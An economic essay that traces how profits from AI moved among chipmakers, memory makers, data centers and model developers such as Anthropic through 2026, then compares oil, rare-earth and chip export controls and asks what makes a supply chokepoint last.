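Suppose a unit of AI service needs one chip, which costs $10 to make, and one place in a data center, which costs $5 to provide. Customers will buy 100 units at $50 each, or 150 at $40. Chipmakers can supply 100 chips, and data centers have room for 150. Data center owners with empty space undercut one another until they earn about $5 a place, so chipmakers can charge $45 and make $35 on each chip. If chipmakers then expand to 200 chips, the 150 places in data centers become the limit. The service sells for $40, and chipmakers compete their price down to about $10. Data center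 owners can then charge $30 and make $25 on each place without having improved anything.

Real prices adjust more slowly. Long contracts lock in old prices, some suppliers (such as ASML) choose to charge less than they could, and a company with few rivals can keep its prices high after a shortage ends.

Model weights can't run short in this way, because whoever has the file can copy it. A developer earns a rent only if its model is better than the alternatives, much as the best land in Ricardo's theory earns a rent only because other land is worse. Suppose a megawatt of chips brings in $15 million a year running a free open-weight model and $50 million running the best model. If no other model comes close, the leading developer can rent the chips for little more than $15 million and keep nearly $35 million. But if a rival's model would bring in $40 million, the rival will bid up to that amount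 for scarce chips. The leader has to match the bid, which leaves it about $10 million. While chips are scarce, a short lag between models therefore moves money from developers to chip owners.

### From chips to memory to models

Nvidia profited first. Its net income rose from $4.4 billion in the year to January 2023 to $72.9 billion in the year to January 2025, according to its annual reports. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips and many others, earned about half as much in 2024, even though Nvidia had no comparable supplier to turn to. Dylan Patel says one reason is that TSMC raises its prices very slowly.

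The developers paid for much of this. Patel says that OpenAI lost money on each use of GPT-4, and that until about mid-2025 developers sold their services for less than the computing cost. Investors made up the difference. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, though that sum also covers research.

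Memory makers profited next. In 2023, by Patel's account, they made no money from AI memory. SK Hynix, the leading supplier, had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won that year, mostly because of a slump in ordinary memory, and an operating profit of 23.5 trillion won in 2024. By August 2026, Patel thought memory makers had raised their prices quickly and were capturing much more of the value than TSMC.

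Then model developers began to earn money too. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell to 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, and the company made an operating profit in the second quarter.

### The price of a megawatt

The stages are easier to compare using prices per megawatt of computing capacity per year. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) converted several prices to this unit in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, partly from the accounts of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Dylan Patel supplied the figures for ordinary contracts, SpaceX and Anthropic.

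| What a customer buys | Millions of dollars per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Electricity | about 0.8 |
| Space in a data center | about 2 |
| Chips from CoreWeave, average over existing contracts | 9 |
| Chips on ordinary contracts | 10–15 |
| Output of an open-weight model (Tunguz's model) | 15 |
| Chips from CoreWeave on new four- and five-year contracts, early November 2026 | 20–25 |
| Chips from SpaceX on short contracts | 25–40 |
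| Output of Anthropic's models | up to 50 |

Dylan Patel thought OpenAI and Anthropic might take all the value, until SpaceX showed it could rent chips to Anthropic and Google for two or three times the usual price. At $40 million a megawatt, SpaceX would recover the cost of its equipment in about a year. Few chip owners can do the same, because most must sign a customer before they build. Patel expected most compute to sell for less than $20 million a megawatt even at the end of 2027. CoreWeave's average is probably low for the same reason. It signed most of its contracts before prices rose, so its early customers have kept the gain.

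A developer earns the $50 million per megawatt only on the compute that serves customers, typically 40 percent of its total. Across all its compute, it earns $20 million per megawatt, which would not cover SpaceX's prices.

### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The first-quarter figures in the table are derived from the half-year totals.

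| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure cost per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about 72 cents | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 48 cents | profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 58 cents | loss of $567 million |

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss primarily to two items, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first was $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. The second was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of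 it came from the rising value of the company's convertible notes and has little to do with how the business performed.

Some of Anthropic's extra cost probably became SpaceX's profit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that one unnamed customer paid SpaceX $5,028 million in the same quarter, 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue. Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic, though neither company's filing confirms it. SpaceX made its first profit as a public company that quarter, mainly because of its AI business, according to *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026).

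Dylan Patel's prices give a rough idea of how much the shortage added to the price of compute. If $5.0 billion bought compute at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, the same compute at $13 million would have cost $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion. The premium would have been $2.4 billion to $3.4 billion, several times Anthropic's operating loss. On those figures, a company with weaker models made more from the demand for Claude that quarter than Anthropic did.

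Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. It has committed about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or falls under agreements that a party can end. The remaining $682 billion equals about ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

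These promises also make the suppliers depend on Anthropic. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies are borrowing to build that capacity, relying on Anthropic's promise to pay. If Anthropic's revenue stalled, they and their lenders would share the loss.

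### Falling rents in November

The shortage eased within weeks of the filing, at least for some chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. According to a Chinese summary, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent. New American export rules had left more chips for customers in the United States, while costlier financing and delays in building data centers had weakened demand.

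SpaceX, which had gained so much from the shortage, was among the first to cut prices. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it lowered the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. After Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, when the market rate was $6.53. In June, JPMorgan estimated that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

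Prices have since moved in both directions. In the last week of November, the rent on Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, while the rent on the newer B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). In early December, brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they did not need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). But Musk said that rents for large clusters with fast connections were rising sharply (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise*, 2026). He rents out such clusters and so has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because training a large model requires many chips that can exchange data quickly. Part of the shortage may have moved from chips in general to large, well-connected clusters.

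Current rents are far above cost. A B300 rented at $10.85 an hour earns about $95,000 in a year of continuous use. If it draws 2.1 to 2.5 kilowatts, as the GPUs in Nvidia's similar GB300 racks do, it earns $38 million to $46 million per megawatt, around three times Dylan Patel's cost figure. But a 30 to 40 percent cut to CoreWeave's new long-term price of $20 million to $25 million would leave $12 million to $17.5 million, which is close to cost. Customers seem willing to pay a large premium for chips today but almost none for chips over the next several years, which would make sense if they expected the shortage to end. This inference is rough because the prices come from different sellers and cover different chips.

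### Land, power and buildings

Owners of land and energy have so far earned little from AI. Tunguz modeled an AI supply chain in which the final application sells for $25 million per megawatt per year, and divided that price among the chain's five stages.

| Stage | Share of the final price |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 3% |
| Data center | 5% |
| Cloud company that rents out the chips | 28% |
| Company that runs the model | 24% |
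| Application | 40% |

Tunguz calls these shares of gross profit, but electricity's 3 percent is the power company's entire revenue, so its profit is smaller. The landowner's income must come out of the data center's 5 percent. Even in a year of complaints about scarce power, asking rents for mid-sized blocks of data center space in the main North American markets rose only about 4 percent.

The estimates for the upper stages are less reliable. The application's large share comes from a 40 percent margin that Tunguz assumed, and Dylan Patel thinks applications have so far generated very little value. Tunguz also left out the makers of chips and memory, so the cloud companies' 28 percent share includes the money they pay those makers. CoreWeave's accounts suggest that cloud companies may keep little of it. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion, depreciation of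 $1.89 billion and an operating profit of $207 million. It then owed its lenders $846 million in net interest, and its shareholders were left with a loss of $709 million.

### What users have gained

Dylan Patel thinks that users of AI have captured most of its value so far. His examples are the trading firm Jane Street, which he says makes far more from the models than Anthropic makes in profit, and Meta, which uses them to improve its advertising and keep people on its apps longer. He gave no figures for either, and Jane Street sponsors the podcast on which he said this. Users do not report what they would have earned without AI, so company accounts do not show how much they have gained from it.

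The prices partly support him. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. By Parekh's figures, the price of its tokens fell 49 percent between late August and late November, while the rent on a B200 rose 48 percent. Customers and chip owners gained during those months, and Anthropic was squeezed between them. Open-weight models also limit what it can charge. In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, Ornn Data (2026), a company that tracks chip rents, estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Anyone who can switch to that model has a strong bargaining position with a developer.

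### Computing's share of the economy

The longer history of computing suggests that high rents for chip owners may not last. In a June 2026 conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, Dwarkesh Patel cited the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, although the number of transistors has grown at least a trillion-fold. Trammell offered a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it.

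Computing's share of the economy can fall this way even as people buy far more of it. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, it falls about 1,000-fold in 15 years. If people then buy 1,000 times as much, their spending stays the same, and if the economy has meanwhile grown by half, computing's share has dropped by a third. For the share to rise, the quantity has to grow fast enough to outpace the falling price and economic growth combined.

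AI may have changed this. Dwarkesh Patel said that an H100 cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, although much better chips were available. If the value of computation had halved every 18 months, the rent would have fallen to a quarter. Measures of the rent differ, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for transactions and an advertised median of $3.53 for the same week in October. But even if the rent had halved, the chip would have held its value better than the old pattern implies.

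Imas attributed the change to a new use for computing, which raised demand again after people had nearly had enough of the old uses. Trammell compared the question to asking a Mongolian in the distant past to predict what people would buy once machines made everything. That person might have expected people to tire of yurts and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers, because nobody could foresee the goods that would be invented. Computing's share could keep rising if AI keeps producing new uses, but if AI is a single new use, however large, the share could rise for some years and then fall again. Three years of firm rents cannot settle this, and the cuts in November are a reason for caution. Imas added that economists lack data on how demand responds to falling prices, which a forecast would need.

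### Profits while people still earn wages

The record since 2023 is good evidence that profits in this industry follow shortages and do not stay at one stage for long. It is much weaker evidence about land, because both those who expect landowners to gain power and their opponents would predict low rents today.

Today's profits also come from an economy in which wages, paid throughout the supply chain, make up much of the cost. Trammell noted that if one traces American computers and electronics back through all their suppliers, capital receives only about 50 percent of the price, a share that has been stable. Most of the rest goes to workers, including those who build the machines that make the chips. Transformative AI would remove these labor costs. Buyers might then get lower prices, or the owners of a remaining bottleneck might collect the savings, and the current division of profits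 among Nvidia, SK Hynix and Anthropic does not show which would happen.

Wages also support the price of AI work. The estimate that a gigawatt of AI workers could do $100 billion of work a year, or $100 million per megawatt, assumes that each worker replaces a $100,000 salary. But Dylan Patel pointed out that a million new software engineers would lower what software engineers are paid. If competition among AI workers cut the going rate to $10,000, a megawatt of them could earn at most $10 million a year, which would barely pay for the chips at today's prices.

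## What embargoes and export controls have achieved

Sellers of an input such as gallium gain power from being able to refuse a sale, but this power does not appear in company accounts. Governments have refused sales often enough to leave a record. For each case, it helps to ask what the government withheld, what it demanded, how the target adapted and how long the advantage lasted.

Some governments withhold a good to change another country's policy, as Arab oil exporters did in 1973. Such an embargo succeeds if the target gives way. Others mainly want the target to have less of the good, as the United States has in restricting chip sales to China. They may demand nothing, and their controls succeed for as long as the target stays weaker.

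### Oil in 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbors, Arab oil exporters stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands and cut their total production. They demanded that Israel withdraw from the territories it had occupied in 1967. Within three months, the price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12.

The Arab oil exporters' refusal to sell to particular countries in 1973 achieved little, because oil companies supplied those countries from elsewhere and sent the Arab oil to other buyers. The exporters' production cuts did the damage, and they affected every importer. Japan and the European Community issued statements that leaned toward the Arab position, and American diplomats arranged partial Israeli pullbacks in Egypt and Syria. But Israel did not return to its 1967 borders, and most of the exporters lifted the embargo on the United States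 in March 1974, after five months.

The high price lasted much longer. It encouraged oil companies to drill in Alaska and the North Sea, power companies to burn coal or uranium, and drivers to buy smaller cars. Rich importers also agreed to hold emergency stocks. OPEC, which included the main Arab exporters, produced about half the world's oil in 1973 and less than a third in 1985, and the price collapsed the next year. The exporters had high incomes for about twelve years, but their political leverage lasted only a few months and won them only part of what they had demanded.

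### Rare earths in 2025

China used rare earths, a group of 17 metals, more successfully. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles working at high temperatures. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs, China began requiring a license for each export of these two and five other rare earths. By September its rare-earth exports to the United States had fallen 24.6 percent from a year earlier, according to a timeline that Caixin Global (2025) marks as AI-generated. The fall was modest, but manufacturers keep small stocks and one missing magnet can stop an assembly line. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May.

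In April the American government had banned sales to China of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip. In July it let sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets. Rare earth exports recovered in June and July, although S&P Global (2026) reports that European car-parts makers found the licensing unpredictable for the rest of the year.

A larger confrontation followed in the autumn. The Commerce Department keeps a list of foreign companies that need a license to buy American technology. On September 29 it announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the license requirement to any company at least half owned by a listed one. China responded on October 9 with much broader controls. They added five more rare earths and, for the first time, covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires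 January 10* (2026). Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) notes that even trace amounts brought goods under the controls. Trump then threatened China with a 100 percent tariff.

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and dropped the threatened tariff, and China suspended its October controls. Project Blue's *China to suspend rare earth export controls for one year* (2025) describes the Chinese suspension as a response to the American one. China had forced the United States to suspend a month-old national security rule, a type of measure that American officials had usually refused to negotiate over.

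China gave up less than it seemed to. Its April licensing system stayed in place, according to the law firm Pillsbury. China did agree to issue general licenses, which cover many shipments at once, and by January 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said magnet deliveries were "in the 90s" as a percentage of orders, according to Trivium China's *Busan trade deal at three months*. The Chinese government can still slow deliveries without passing a new rule. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension of the October controls, but only until January 10, 2027, AsiaOne reported. It has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

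This leverage has limits. China was barred from buying Nvidia's best chips throughout. In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls, yet a few days later China extended the gallium suspension. China may have judged the new American rule too minor to retaliate against, or it may be holding its strongest measure in reserve. Zhang (2025), who drew on Chinese-language commentary about Busan, favors the second explanation and describes a government aware of both its dominance and its vulnerabilities.

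An earlier episode shows how slowly the target can adapt. In 2010, after a dispute over a fishing boat, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. Japan then financed an Australian producer, Lynas, and cut China's share of Japan's supply from about 90 percent to about 60. In 2025 China still refined about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. The United States is now making a similar effort. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for its chief product, nearly twice the market price. The mine contains little dysprosium or terbium, so the deal does not directly replace the metals that China restricted first. Washington has also signed supply deals with Australia, Japan, Malaysia and Thailand.

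### Chip controls since 2022

American officials justify the chip controls with what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call weaponized interdependence. World trade in some goods passes through a few hubs, and a state that controls a hub can cut others off. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that controls on chips, networking, advanced memory and know-how can delay China's AI and give the United States time to deploy its own. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is more skeptical and compares the chip controls with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom depended on every ally enforcing the rules on its own companies. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company broke them by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

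The Commerce Department introduced the chip controls in October 2022 and has had to revise them repeatedly.

| Date | What the United States restricted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sales to China of the fastest AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips | Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips and sold the results as the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Chips above a limit on computing power, including the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20, with about a seventh of the H100's computing power |
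| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | Chinese companies had already stockpiled it |
| April 2025 | The H20 | The government reversed itself in July, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip |
| November 2026 | Remote use of chips in other countries | Existing data centers have 90 days to get a license |

Between the last two steps, in December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much stronger than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. His administration had also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that President Biden's officials published in January 2025 but nobody ever enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) says that the controls have expanded since 2022, though "in fits and starts".

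The controls on chipmaking machines have been steadier. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of this equipment, joined the controls in 2023, and ASML has never delivered an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. Chinese fabs can still make advanced chips without these machines, but with more steps and more defects.

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's chips could rent them in Malaysia and use them over the internet. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to send advanced chips to any overseas data center that will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to the rule's official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Data centers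 that already serve such customers must obtain a license by mid-February or risk losing access to future chips.

According to Morrison Foerster, the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the limit is equivalent to

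12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

These would draw about a megawatt, at most 1 percent of the power that Dylan Patel attributes to a leading Chinese developer. Running at half speed, they would take more than eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but they could hold about 20 copies of Kimi K3. Because the limit applies to the combined total of data centers that share work, splitting up a training run is harder. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a leading model abroad, but a Chinese company could still serve customers from many small, separate data centers.

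The rule has two other weak points. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", software that chooses which posts and products people see online. A company that owns both a social network and an AI developer could use the same chips for either purpose, so officials would need to know how the chips were being used. Enforcement also depends on data centers finding out who ultimately owns their customers. To catch smugglers, the rule requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for companies based in the United States.

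### What the chip controls did

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Dylan Patel estimated the effect of export controls on China's AI computing capacity. By his figures, the United States was adding about 45 to 50 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity in 2022, measured in watts, and China 30 to 35 percent. By 2026 the American share was about 70 percent and the Chinese share less than 10 percent. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026. China would have gained 9 gigawatts if it had kept a 30 percent share, but it will probably gain less than 3.

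Much of that came through gaps in the controls. Patel says China still relies mostly on smuggled chips, memory from Samsung, and chips that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei through intermediaries. The January 2025 rules on chip factories target the TSMC route by presuming that advanced chips made for unapproved designers are restricted AI chips. The November rule tightens these rules.

The shares overstate what the controls achieved, for reasons that Patel partly acknowledges. American investors are more willing than Chinese ones to bet on startups, and they would have financed a data center boom without any controls. In 2022 the United States was adding about one and a half times as much capacity as China, and it now adds at least seven times as much. If, for illustration, easier financing alone would have doubled the ratio, the controls and everything else would still have to explain at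 least another doubling. Nobody has measured the actual effect of financing. The Chinese government also caused part of the gap by telling companies not to buy some Nvidia chips that Washington would have allowed.

The advantage may last until about the end of the decade. Patel expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker CXMT to open enough fabs in 2027 and 2028 for China to add 5 to 10 gigawatts of domestic chips in 2028. He thinks it "completely reasonable" that China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, some of it with foreign chips. This would restore its 2022 share, measured in watts, but if most of the chips were Chinese, they would do only as much work as 20 gigawatts of American ones. He warns that forecasts so far ahead are unreliable. He adds that China already subsidizes its chip industry more than the rest of the world combined, so the controls would have achieved much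 less if AI takes longer to transform the economy.

Dwarkesh Patel concluded that the controls would count as a notable success if AI automates research while China is so short of compute. The two shares are better evidence for that view than for the claim that controls have held back Chinese models, which trail the best American ones by only a few months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives DeepSeek as an example of developers adapting to scarce hardware by making their algorithms more efficient. But DeepSeek's success partly reflects a loophole, since it trained the base model behind R1 on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to get around the 2022 rule. Just Security takes a middle position, arguing that controls still impose real costs on the makers of advanced chips but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

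The controls have also cost the United States money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion write-off in one quarter because of the H20 ban, and Chinese chipmakers gained customers who would otherwise have bought American chips.

### Controls on models

Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet. He later published its source code as a printed book, which anybody could legally export and scan. The government dropped most of these controls in 2000.

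The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted nearly three weeks. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that it was hard to sustain because similar abilities were available elsewhere. The order failed to deny foreign customers the capability because they could switch to another model. It worked better as pressure on Anthropic, which had revenue to lose, and the government lifted it only after the company agreed to additional safeguards.

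No government can do the same with published weights. Every download is a complete copy that works without the developer's servers, and its owner can duplicate, rename or retrain it, so deleting the original doesn't affect the copies. To find them all, a government would have to search private computers around the world, including those in countries that welcome the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the Diffusion Rule controlled some closed weights but excluded published ones, and the November rule removed even the control category for closed weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the Diffusion Rule would encourage countries facing American chip limits to turn to open models, since the rule didn't control their weights.

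Khawam thinks controls can still use the chokepoints around the weights. Before publishing a model, a developer needs chips to train it and, if it relies on distillation, access to a better model. After publication, users need chips to run the model and often a company to host it. Governments can act at each point, for example by putting a foreign developer on the Commerce Department's list or by making domestic hosting companies liable for harm. Restricting chips would not prevent harms that require few chips.

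A developer that gives away weights may also gain leverage over the people who use them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) compares China's free models to the telecom equipment Huawei sold around the world. Customers who take the free model may buy the Chinese cloud services and chips that work best with it, and a government can withhold those.

### States with resources but little technology

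Congo's cobalt and the Gulf's oil are also scarce inputs, but their owners depend on foreigners to turn them into advanced products. Many economists think such countries also face a resource curse, in which resource wealth slows growth. Resource exports can push up the currency, which makes other exports uncompetitive, and can encourage corruption. In 1995 Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries where raw materials made up a larger share of GDP grew more slowly between 1971 and 1989.

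Later research has weakened the finding, mainly because Sachs and Warner measured resources relative to the size of the economy. Suppose two countries each mine $1 billion of copper a year, but one has a GDP of $10 billion and the other $100 billion. Mining makes up 10 percent of the first economy and 1 percent of the second. The first country looks ten times as rich in resources only because it produces less of everything else, perhaps due to bad government or poor schools, which would slow its growth with or without the copper.

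In *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials*, Viguié (2026) reviews this debate, including a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found a negligible average effect. He also tested 30 critical minerals with data from 1970 to 2019 and found that neither their share of GDP nor their production per person had a robust effect on growth. The study provides little evidence about transformative AI, because countries with minerals may have escaped the curse by developing industries that employed people.

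Even when a country avoids the resource curse, its minerals do not necessarily give it power over more advanced countries. Indonesia had some success when it banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 and required buyers to process it inside the country. Companies built smelters there, and Indonesia now mines more than half the world's nickel. But Chinese companies built and own most of the smelters and supplied the technology. Indonesia gained jobs, exports and some tax revenue, and China gained more control over nickel refining.

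The Gulf states are trying a similar strategy with energy, offering cheap power, sites and money to companies that build data centers there. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, a company backed by the emirate, would build it, and American companies would operate much of it. Quick access to power is valuable while American grid connections are slow. But electricity is a small part of the price of compute, and many other places have gas or sunshine.

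The chips are much harder to get elsewhere, and the United States has used this as leverage. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the Emirati company agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. Those chips would use less than 90 megawatts, under 2 percent of the planned campus's power capacity. A November 2026 rule restored a license requirement for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states, so the American government still decides how many chips go there.

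The Emirati government could still cut off power to the data centers or send soldiers into them. That threat could matter in a short crisis, especially if an American developer relied on the Gulf for a large part of its compute. But the government's chips would soon be out of date, and it could expect no replacements. Over several years the United States has the stronger position, because it can send the next generation of chips somewhere else.

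### What makes a chokepoint last

| Input | Who can supply it | Time to find a substitute | How the target can retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil in 1973 | Many countries; Arab exporters had about a third of world output | Weeks to reroute tankers, about a decade to cut demand | Buy less oil |
| Rare earths | China refines about 90 percent | Many years | Tariffs and chip controls |
| Advanced chips | A few companies in countries allied with the United States | Until about 2030 or later for China | Withhold rare earths and gallium |
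| Leading AI models | Several developers | Months | Switch to another model |
| Gulf energy | Many countries | About a year or more to build elsewhere | Withhold chips |

A chokepoint lasts longest when there are few suppliers, they cooperate, and substitutes take a long time to build. American chip controls would be much weaker if the Dutch government allowed ASML to sell its best machines to China. The oil exporters lost much of their market within twelve years, while China kept its hold on rare-earth refining for fifteen years after alarming Japan, partly because its refineries sold so cheaply that few competitors could survive. Refusing to sell makes substitutes more profitable, so a government weakens its chokepoint by using it. For example, the guaranteed price for MP Materials came within months of the Chinese controls.

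The effect of a cutoff also depends on stockpiles, which are much cheaper for minerals than for chips. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a five-year stock would cost half a percent of one year's spending on chips. The seller of such a cheap input has great power over buyers who have no stockpile, but much less over those who do. A cutoff of chips is harder to prepare for because chips are expensive and a five-year-old stock would be badly out of date.

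A country that uses a chokepoint must also be able to bear retaliation. In October 2025 the United States and China each held something the other could not quickly replace, and both backed down within weeks. Whichever country found a substitute first would be freer to use its own chokepoint. China would need a way to mass-produce advanced chips without ASML, which Dylan Patel does not expect before the 2030s. The United States would need a large supply of heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, from outside China. Lynas separated its first dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, but only in small quantities.
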